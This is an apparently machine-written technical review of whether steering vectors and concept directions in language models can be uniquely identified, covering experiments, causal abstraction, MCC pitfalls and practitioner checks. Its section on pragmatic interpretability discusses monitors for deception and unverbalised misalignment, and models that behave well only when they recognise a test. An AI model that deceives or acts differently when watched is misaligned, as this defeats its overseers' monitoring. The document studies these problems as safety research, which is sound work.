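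The size of J does not guarantee a nonzero null space either. J has far more rows (about 50,000 tokens) than columns (4,000 activation dimensions), so its null space may contain only the zero vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that its effective rank is much lower because outputs have a low-dimensional structure. The concentration of capacity supports this for individual prompts. But effective rank excludes directions with small effects as well as those with none, and Shafran and Geva found that the sensitive directions change with the context, so directions with little effect on one prompt may matter on another.

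The architecture also makes it somewhat unlikely that a direction never affects the scores. A vector added to the residual stream at a middle layer stays there unless later layers cancel it. The tokens' output vectors usually differ in every direction, which is the diversity condition of Roeder and colleagues. For the added vector never to affect the scores, later layers would therefore have to cancel it exactly for every text. Because of the final normalisation step, scaling up the last activation has almost no effect on the scores in many models, but this ignored direction is that of the activation itself, which differs from text to text.

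Venkatesh and Kurapath also argue that an invertible matrix A can transform the activations if the next layer's weights absorb its inverse. The steering vector v then becomes Av. This is the same intervention in new coordinates, so it does not give a second vector that would work in the original, frozen model.

Even if these objections hold, an engineer who tests a vector on a limited set of prompts and cannot detect small effects may be unable to distinguish it from many other vectors. Whether these vectors would also have similar effects on new prompts is an open question.

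### Tests on Llama and Qwen

The experiments tested three traits (formality, politeness and humour) in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For each trait, Venkatesh and Kurapath computed a difference of means from 50 pairs of prompts at a middle layer. They then added a random perpendicular vector to it and generated ten texts for each of 100 new prompts. They scored each text from 0 to 1 using a formula based on word lists and features such as sentence length.

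These are the averages over ten random vectors:

| Model | Trait | Difference between vectors (Cohen's d) | Correlation of scores | Random vector alone, relative to v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Formality | 0.075 | 0.285 | 100.4% |
| Qwen | Politeness | 0.092 | 0.414 | 100.6% |
| Qwen | Humour | 0.072 | 0.044 | 100.5% |
| Llama | Formality | 0.096 | 0.192 | 96.8% |
| Llama | Politeness | 0.085 | 0.347 | 100.4% |
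| Llama | Humour | 0.119 | 0.016 | 95.9% |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and values below 0.2 conventionally count as negligible. Venkatesh and Kurapath take the small differences to confirm that the vectors are equivalent. The conference abstract of *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* emphasises that perpendicular vectors keep 95–100% of the original effect.

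The last column suggests a different explanation. A random vector, with none of v added, scored as well as v. If v made text more polite, the random vector should have scored much lower. More likely, neither vector had much effect on the scores. For example, if unsteered text scores 0.88, text steered with v scores 0.89 and text steered with a random vector scores 0.88, the random vector's score is 99% of v's, even though the random vector had no effect.

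Some indirect evidence supports this reading. In a further test at several steering strengths, Venkatesh and Kurapath describe gaps of up to 0.022 in Qwen's formality scores as less than 2.5%, which implies scores of roughly 0.9 out of 1. Scores that high leave little room for a formality vector to raise them.

Venkatesh and Kurapath expected equivalent vectors to give highly correlated scores, but the correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.41. These low correlations also count against equivalence, though they are hard to interpret without a comparison of v with itself, because random sampling of the texts would lower them even for identical vectors.

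The perturbation may also have been small. Venkatesh and Kurapath chose the perpendicular component so that the new vector had about the same length as the original vector, v. But adding a perpendicular component always lengthens a vector. Unless they also shortened the sum, limiting the increase to, say, 5% would mean that the component was at most 32% as long as v and the new vector was within 18 degrees of v.

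A convincing test would start with a vector that clearly works, such as one that raises politeness from 0.3 to 0.8. If very different vectors produced the same rise on many kinds of prompts, the claim of equivalence would have real support.

### Vectors fixed by activations

Even if some direction had no effect on a model's outputs for any prompt, the positive theorems would still hold, because they determine the vector from activations, not from behaviour. For example, suppose the later layers use only the first coordinate of a two-dimensional activation, and changing the tone from cold to warm shifts the activation by (1,1). Steering with (1,0) or (1,1) then gives the same outputs. But pairs of texts that differ only in tone have activations that differ by multiples of (1,1), so the sparse shift theorem identifies (1,1), up to scale.

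The theorem cannot show that the second half of that vector is irrelevant to the output. The model's behaviour can show this, but it cannot determine how the activations represent tone. An engineer who wants to know both has to combine the theorem with behavioural evidence.

Venkatesh and Kurapath list four further assumptions that can restore uniqueness: independent concepts, a sparse steering vector, data from several environments, and consistency across layers. The independence assumption relies on the activations, as in independent component analysis. The sparsity assumption is less convincing because it requires the steering vector to have few non-zero coordinates, and rotating the residual stream can make a sparse vector dense without changing the model's behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath leave empirical comparisons of the four assumptions to future work.

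### Causal abstraction

Another approach is to begin with a hypothesis about the computation. In causal abstraction, a researcher writes down a small causal model and tests whether the network implements it. The best-known method for language models is distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and co-authors developed. A simple application would go as follows:

1. The researcher proposes that tone determines whether the next word is "lovely" or "plain".
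2. The method chooses a subspace of the activation to stand for tone.
3. The network processes a cold text and a warm one. The researcher replaces the cold text's component in that subspace with the warm text's component.
4. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now continue the cold text with "lovely". The method adjusts the subspace to make such predictions succeed as often as possible over many pairs.

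This approach is supervised because the researcher supplies both the variables and the arrows between them. But it directly tests the effect on the output, which the recovery theorems do not.

Most definitions of abstraction also require that all the low-level values covered by one high-level value have the same effects, as Xia and Bareinboim (2025) explain in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*. In one of their examples, a nutritionist adds two kinds of cholesterol into a total, although one kind raises the rate of heart disease and the other lowers it. The effect of raising the total then depends on which kind increases. "Warm" has the same problem if a language model treats affectionate and enthusiastic descriptions differently.

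One proposal is to treat an intervention on the total as a random choice among the low-level interventions it covers. The intervention then has a definite effect, but that effect is an average. Suppose half of the warm descriptions are affectionate and lead to "lovely" 90% of the time, while the other half are enthusiastic and lead to it 10% of the time. Making a description "warm" would then lead to "lovely" 50% of the time, which is a poor guide to either kind.

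Several abstractions may also fit the same network. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained small networks on logical functions and enumerated the candidate explanations. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, several interpretations of a single circuit, several algorithms aligned with one network, and several subspaces aligned with one algorithm.

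*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves a more general result. If any invertible function may link activations to the algorithm's variables, then under fairly mild assumptions every network can match every algorithm, because the function can do the computation itself. It can compute tone from the activation, and when tone is changed, its inverse can return an activation that leads to the required word. In the paper's experiments, language models with random weights matched the proposed algorithm perfectly, even though they could not do the task.

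Requiring the link to be linear rules out this trick, but the result then depends on the linear representation hypothesis, as most of the recovery theorems do. Even a linear link can be misleading. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for warm texts and 0 for cold ones, but the later layers don't use it. The second coordinate affects the output but is 0 for every natural text. Information about tone reaches the output by another route, which adds 0.3 to a score for warm texts and subtracts 0.3 for cold ones. The network writes "lovely" if the sum of the score and the second coordinate is positive.

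If we swap the component along (1,1) from a warm text, (1,0), into a cold one, (0,0), the result is (0.5,0.5). The total becomes −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2, so the network writes "lovely". Swapping from cold to warm gives (0.5,−0.5) and a total of −0.2, so the network writes "plain". Both swaps change the output as predicted, although the network never uses this representation of tone. Makelov and colleagues described such illusions in 2023.

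Identifying the column from activation data would expose this error. Natural texts that differ in tone differ only in the first coordinate, so the column for tone is (1,0), and swapping along it does not change the output. The example suggests that it works best to identify the direction from activation data first and then test its influence on the output.

### The pragmatic objection

Many researchers would question whether this is necessary. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from reverse-engineering networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) propose working directly on safety problems and measuring progress on proxy tasks, measurable stand-ins for the real goal. They recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing and steering, and introducing more complex ones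 only if those fail.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has similarly shifted from fully decomposing networks towards research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers increasingly need to inspect activations. Another is the need to investigate incidents in which models misbehaved.

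There is a strong case for choosing monitors by their measured performance. An identifiability theorem's guarantee holds only under assumptions that nobody can fully check on a deployed model. An engineer can, however, measure whether a monitor catches misbehaviour in realistic held-out cases. If a simple probe does this better than an autoencoder with a uniqueness theorem, the engineer should use the probe. Results so far often favour simple methods. For example, linear probes beat the sparse shift autoencoder on refusal.

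Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy transfers to the real goal only if the evidence rules out explanations that would pass the proxy but fail the goal. For example, if every deceptive answer in a test set is also evasive, a monitor that detects deception and one that detects only evasiveness can both score 100%. When the deployed model starts to lie confidently, the second monitor misses every lie. More data of the same kind would not have revealed the difference, but a few confident lies in the test set would have. Joshi and colleagues cite a finding by Kantamneni and co-authors that probes built on SAE features fail when the distribution of texts changes, and attribute the failure to training data that did not sufficiently constrain the features.

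The reply's logic is sound, but it requires less than full identifiability. The engineer needs to exclude only the rivals that would fail in deployment. If deceptive answers are still evasive in deployment, either monitor will work. Joshi and colleagues accept a version of this point when they say that classification needs only the weakest grade of recovery. A pragmatist can also choose more varied proxy tasks, which is much the same as meeting the theorems' requirement that concepts vary separately. The theory adds a way to work out which variation is missing.

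There is also little evidence so far that features with identifiability guarantees transfer better in practice. The best evidence is probably that Concept Component Analysis outperformed ordinary SAEs when the test texts differed from the training texts, but a better-chosen proxy might have removed this advantage.

The forum post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises a different objection to the pragmatic view. It argues that if researchers judge interpretability tools against black-box methods on a metric, the work that survives will be whatever improves the metric, whether or not it produces understanding. This matters less for a monitor, which is meant to detect something, than for an investigation, which is meant to explain it.

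Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* opens with Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises that it is being tested, a case where the difference is important. Suppose an auditor suppresses a direction associated with recognising a test, and the model then misbehaves more often. The model may have behaved well before because it recognised the test. But the direction might also represent general caution, and suppressing caution could increase misbehaviour even in a model that did not recognise the test. The auditor cannot tell from the rise in misbehaviour which explanation is right.

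Lindsey lists among the team's priorities both monitoring for misalignment that models do not express in words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Developers can judge a monitor by the share of known incidents it catches. There is usually no known correct answer against which to check a proposed root cause, so the auditor in this example would need texts in which caution and recognition of a test vary separately, and would then have to intervene on each.

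## From theorems about ideal data to trained models

Even an auditor who finds texts in which caution and recognition of a test vary separately has only finitely many texts. The recovery theorems assume unlimited data, a model that fits those data exactly, and a true process that belongs to the assumed class. All three assumptions fail to some degree in practice, and theorems that require them to hold exactly do not establish how much error a small failure causes.

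A finite sample may lack the cases that a proof depends on. If tone changes but colour doesn't in 1% of pairs, a sample of 200 pairs has a 13% chance of containing no such pair. Counting non-zero entries then gives no reason to reject a code that mixes tone and colour. More data would solve this problem, but not the other two.

### Close predictions, different representations

If two models make exactly the same next-token predictions, and there is enough variety among the tokens, their final activations differ only by an invertible matrix. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that nearly equal predictions don't guarantee this relationship, even approximately. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same.

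A small example shows how their construction works. Suppose activations have two coordinates and there are four possible next words, two for pink products ("rose", "blush") and two for grey ones ("slate", "ash"). The words' output vectors have length ρ and point in four directions. Each text calls for one of the words, and its activation has length 1 and points the same way as that word's vector. The second model swaps two of the words:

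| Direction | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| East | rose | rose |
| North | blush | slate |
| West | slate | blush |
| South | ash | ash |

In both models the correct word scores ρ, its two neighbours score 0 and the opposite word scores −ρ. The models therefore differ only on words to which both assign low probability. At ρ = 3 the correct word has a probability of 0.91 and the KL divergence between the models is 0.13. At ρ = 10 the probability is 0.9999 and the divergence is 0.0005.

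The activations do not depend on ρ, so they differ between the two models just as much as before. The texts for "rose" and "slate" have opposite activations in Model 1 but perpendicular ones in Model 2. Any matrix would keep them opposite, so no matrix maps Model 1's activations to Model 2's. A linear probe can separate pink from grey in Model 1, where the pink texts lie east and north, but not in Model 2, where the pink texts lie east and west and the grey ones north and south.

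In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, raising the vectors' length from 3 to 18 cut the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but a similarity score that equals 1 for linearly related representations never rose above 0.001. They also trained image classifiers with two-dimensional representations. In one, the truck cluster lay between the clusters for automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between those for automobiles and horses. These two classifiers had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the KL divergence between their predictions was about 1.1. The classifier result is therefore evidence that equally accurate models, as measured by test loss, can have different representations, but it isn't evidence that models with similar predictions do.

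Closeness does carry over under a distance that gives full weight to unlikely words. For each word y, let ψ be the spread, across texts, of its log odds against a reference word. The main term of the distance is the largest value, over words, of

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_x\left[\frac{\log p(y\mid x)}{\psi(y;p)}-\frac{\log p'(y\mid x)}{\psi(y;p')}\right]},$$

and a similar term covers variation across words. If the distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of activation dimensions. In the example, the log odds of "blush" against "slate" after a "rose" text are ρ in one model and −ρ in the other, so the distance stays large however small the KL divergence becomes.

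The bound is loose and is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is about 0.0002 for the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B. In small synthetic tests, wider networks had smaller distances and more similar representations, so the relationship may hold well beyond the range where the bound applies.

A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), proves a guarantee of representational similarity using a distance based on differences in token scores. KL divergence bounds this distance when no probability is close to zero, but the bound is too loose to be useful. This matters for distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. On synthetic and image data, students trained to match the teacher's token scores kept more of its linearly readable concepts than students trained on KL divergence. A distilled copy may therefore lose a concept direction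 even if it makes nearly the same predictions as the original.

### Assumptions that are slightly wrong

Some identifiability guarantees fail as soon as their assumptions are even slightly wrong. Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, give an example with two independent Gaussian concepts. Rotating each point around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged, but no single matrix can undo all of these rotations.

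A theorem that assumes piecewise linear mixing excludes this swirl because it is curved. But piecewise linear functions can approximate the swirl arbitrarily closely, so in practice it is hard to tell from the data whether there is a swirl. Buchholz and Schölkopf generated data with such an approximation and started training a variational autoencoder at the true solution. Training moved the model from that solution to a simple rotation of the data. The true solution was identifiable in theory, but the evidence for it was too weak to overcome the network's bias toward simple functions.

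They also prove a more encouraging result. Suppose activations are almost linear in concepts,

$$z = Ac + \eta\,h(c),$$

where h is nonlinear and η is small. If the concepts are independent and non-Gaussian, and meet some further technical conditions, independent component analysis has a solution with an MCC of at least 1 − Cη². We can see where the square comes from by adding an unrelated error, η times as large as the concept, to a recovered concept. Its correlation with the truth is then $1/\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$, or about 1 − η²/2. An error of 10% lowers the correlation by only 0.005, and one of 30% lowers it by 0.04.

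The constant C depends on the concepts and on A, so the theorem gives no figure for a real model. It also shows only that a good solution exists, and an algorithm might return a different one. Buchholz and Schölkopf extend the result to nonlinear mixing that nearly preserves small distances. They use a theorem from the study of elastic materials, which shows that if a map is close to some rotation at every point, even if the rotation varies between points, it is close to a single rotation and shift overall.

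Noise may violate the assumptions too. Many proofs assume that the observation divides into parts that are independent given the concepts. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure*, consider chest X-rays, where the depth of a patient's breath affects several regions of the image and may itself depend on the disease. They prove that the recovery error is at most proportional to a bound on the dependence that remains between the parts. However, they define recovery only up to a smooth invertible function of all the concepts together, which could still mix them. They leave approximate recovery of separate concepts to future work.

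### A light tunnel with known causes

Few tests of causal representation learning use real data, because the true causes are rarely known. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) avoids this problem by using a light tunnel, a chamber containing a coloured lamp, two rotating polarising filters, a camera and light sensors. The experimenters set all five causes themselves, which were the lamp's red, green and blue brightness and the two filter angles. A supervised network could recover all five from the images, so the images contained enough information to determine them.

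The experimenters chose the settings so that each method's assumptions about the hidden variables held. The mixing function, which maps settings to measurements, was the only part they did not control. They then repeated each test with a noiseless simulator.

| Method | Data it uses | Real tunnel | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive learning | An intervention on each cause | MCC 0.29 | MCC 0.89 |
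| Multiview learning | Several kinds of measurement at once | Colours recovered, angles not | Much the same |
| CITRIS | Sequences with known intervention targets | R² 0.09 | R² 0.12 |

R² is the share of variance explained, here for each cause by the learned variables meant to represent it.

The contrastive method is Buchholz and colleagues' method for nonlinear mixing. Its assumptions about mixing probably failed in the real tunnel, since it did well on the simulator. The method assumes that the same settings always produce the same image, but in the real tunnel the lamp flickers, the sensors add noise, and the filters change the strength of that noise.

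Noise cannot explain the other two failures. The multiview method had a sensor that measured each filter angle almost directly, but its image network did not learn to extract the angles. Gamella and colleagues could not find out why CITRIS failed. They left out its step for choosing among trained models, which requires the true causes, so they did not test the method exactly as published. They searched many training settings and reproduced the original synthetic experiments, but concede that a different network design might have done better.

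The contrastive result is the most relevant to language models. A model computes z from the text without noise, but the concepts do not determine the text. Two copywriters would describe the same pink frame in equally warm but different words. Unless the list of concepts includes every such choice of words, activations are a noisy function of concepts, and the noise may well depend on the concepts' values.

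### Known concepts in language models

Mueller and colleagues tested sparse shift autoencoders on sentences whose concepts were also known (voice, tense, sentiment and domain), with 11 possible values in all. To correlate two of the values, they oversampled sentences that were both positive and about science.

Linear probes kept their accuracy until the correlation between sentiment and domain reached about 0.5, and then their accuracy declined. The average scores probably understate the effect, because the correlation involved only one value of sentiment and one of domain. Capturing a concept fully generally took about ten SAE features.

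In their steering test, they set the best-correlated feature for each concept value to five times its highest normal activation and used probes on the last layer to measure the effect on all the concepts. Selectivity is the size of the intended change divided by the total size of the changes in other concepts. The averages were:

| Model | Autoencoder | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
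| Pythia | ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Pythia | TopK | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Pythia | Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Gemma | ReLU | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Gemma | TopK | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Gemma | Sparse shift | 0.37 | 0.36 |

A score of 0.3 means the side effects add up to more than three times the intended effect. They are spread over seven to nine values of other concepts, so each averages about 40% of the intended effect. Higher correlation in the training data did not consistently make steering less selective, so it can't be the main cause of the side effects.

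One possible cause is that picking features by correlation selects those that detect a concept well, but these features don't necessarily steer it cleanly. Another is that five times the highest normal activation may be too strong.

Mueller and colleagues also steered pairs of features together. The sum of their individual effects predicted the joint effect with an R² of at least 0.98. Additivity does not show that the features are separate, though. In the earlier steering example, the rival's columns also have additive effects, yet its vector for tone still changes colour.

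### Directions that hold across contexts

A direction learned in one context can fail in another for two reasons. It may have picked up something that merely accompanied the concept, or the model may represent the concept differently in the two contexts, which would violate z = Ac. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, try to handle both. Their method, CARE, gives each concept a shared direction $w_0$ and, for each environment e, a perpendicular correction $w_e$. It predicts the concept from

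$$w_0\cdot z + w_e\cdot z + b,$$

and learns both directions together. The shared direction can also be used alone when the environment is unknown.

In one test, 95% of the harmful training prompts were disguised, for example as role-play, and 95% of the harmless ones were direct. The test sets then weakened or reversed this pattern. These are the accuracies on Gemma-2B:

| Method | Same pattern | No pattern | Reversed pattern |
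|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 94.7% | 69.3% | 44.0% |
| Logistic regression | 94.5% | 70.8% | 46.5% |
| CARE, shared direction | 91.0% | 86.8% | 81.5% |
| CARE, with correction | 96.7% | 70.4% | 43.4% |

The correction evidently relies on the pattern, unlike the shared direction, which mostly doesn't. The result was weaker on Qwen2.5-7B, where the shared direction fell to 44.5% at one layer and 51.5% at another. One of the two CARE versions was significantly the most accurate in 28 of the 30 combinations of task, model, layer and test set. On 400 prompts from a new dataset, the shared direction reached 79.7% on Gemma, and the best alternative reached 66.5%.

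The steering results are harder to interpret. Karlekar and colleagues measured whether an intervention made the opposite continuation more likely, such as "are" in place of "is". CARE had the strongest effect in 19 of the 30 cases and the difference of means in the other 11. On GPT-2, the difference of means classified subjects as singular or plural with accuracies of 93%, 50% and 6% on the three test sets, close to the 95%, 50% and 5% that a detector of sentence complexity would score if it ignored number. This vector still had the strongest steering effect on the reversed set, so changing the verb is weak evidence that a vector represents number.

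CARE cannot remove a confusion that is the same in every environment. If pink goes with warm in both shops, the shared direction for warmth may include pink. CARE's success here also depends on the 5% of training examples that broke the pattern.

### Predicting side effects before steering

An engineer with thousands of features cannot steer each one to see what else it changes. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, asked whether measurements that take little compute could predict these side effects. For 300 features in each of four models, Duan added the feature's vector to the activation and recorded how consistently this affected token scores across texts and how many features changed in a later layer. The predictors included overlap with other dictionary vectors, how often features were active together, and the vector's direct effect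 on token scores.

The rank correlations between predicted and measured values were:

| Model | Consistency | Number of later features changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.63 |

Duan then used the predictions to choose new features and steered them on new texts. In Llama, features with good predictions had fewer side effects than those with bad predictions (0.21 later features changed per unit of effect, against 0.28) but were not significantly more consistent. In Pythia, they were more consistent (0.88 against 0.80) but did not have clearly fewer side effects. In GPT-2, they did better on both measures, and in Gemma, they did slightly better on side effects only.

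The best single predictor also varied between models. In GPT-2 it was overlap between dictionary vectors, which fits the argument that steering along one vector disturbs others that are not perpendicular to it. But the number of changed features is an imperfect measure of side effects, because if a concept is spread over ten features, changing that concept alone would alter all ten.

### What MCC can hide

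Many of these results rely on the MCC, which needs concept labels unless researchers use it only to compare training runs. The MCC can mislead even when the labels are correct. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) proves that a code that mixes concepts can score close to 1 when the concepts are strongly correlated. Suppose the two learned values are c₁ + 0.8c₂ and 0.8c₁ + c₂, and both concepts have variance 1. The MCC is 0.78 if the concepts are independent and 0.98 if their correlation is 0.9, though the code is equally mixed in both cases. Stronger correlation does not always raise the score, because a learned value such as c₁ − c₂ nearly vanishes when the concepts are almost equal.

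The number of features matters because the MCC picks the best match for each concept. *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark of simulated scenes, uses an "over-complete" version that explicitly keeps only the learned variables that fit best. With enough candidates, some will fit by chance. For m random features and n samples, Joshi and colleagues estimate that the score is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}}.$$

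For 2,304 random features and the 100 to 200 word pairs in each dataset used to test the sparse shift autoencoder, this gives a score of 0.28 to 0.39. A score of 0.5 on such data is therefore much less impressive than it looks. Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting a random code's score alongside the real one.

The MCC can also be too low when a concept is spread over several learned values, because no single value correlates with it perfectly, even if together they determine it exactly. Predicting each concept from the whole code avoids this problem, but *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) argues that the R² of such a prediction measures predictability, not identifiability. In the shop where tone equals 0.8 times colour plus noise, if colour and the noise both have variance 1, a code that contains only colour still explains 39% of the variance in tone.

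### Checks for a practitioner

**Rank of the observed shifts.** If activations are linear, the sparse shift theorem's conditions on the span of the shifts and on the columns of $A_V$ both hold exactly when the matrix of activation differences has rank |V|. An engineer who meant to vary five concepts but finds only three substantial directions cannot separate all five. Finding more than five directions is less informative, because incidental differences in wording also add directions. Repeating the calculation on each half of the data helps show which directions recur.

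Each concept must stay fixed in some data pairs while each of the others changes. An engineer can label a sample of data pairs and count how often this happens for every ordered pair of concepts, which makes 90 counts for ten concepts. A count of zero may mean that the learned representation mixes the two concepts, or that the sample missed the combination by chance. A sample needs about 300 data pairs to have a 95% chance of including a combination that occurs in 1% of them. For two on/off concepts, a change in either one alone must also be more common than a change in both, whether they change in the same direction or in opposite directions.

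The theorems assume that training finds an optimum and that all optima agree up to order and scale. An engineer can test this by training with several random seeds and comparing both the codes and the decoder columns, since steering depends on the columns. Although runs can agree on a wrong answer, disagreement means either that the data do not single out one answer or that training did not find it.

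**Held-out pairs that change one concept** test whether a column stands for a single concept. An editor could change only the tone of some descriptions, and the engineer could then compare the learned tone vector with the resulting differences in activations. Comparing whole activations is too weak a test, as the cosine of 0.998 in the earlier example showed. In that example, the true difference is (1,1) and the rival's vector is (2,1). Even after the best rescaling, the error is 32% of the true difference's length.

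The pairs should come from several contexts, because linearity requires the step to be the same in each one, for example for both pink and grey frames. Karlekar and colleagues measure how much differences between steps matter by swapping the corrections that CARE learned for two contexts and recording the loss of accuracy. In tests with concepts they had built, the loss was close to zero when the contexts shared one direction and large when the directions conflicted.
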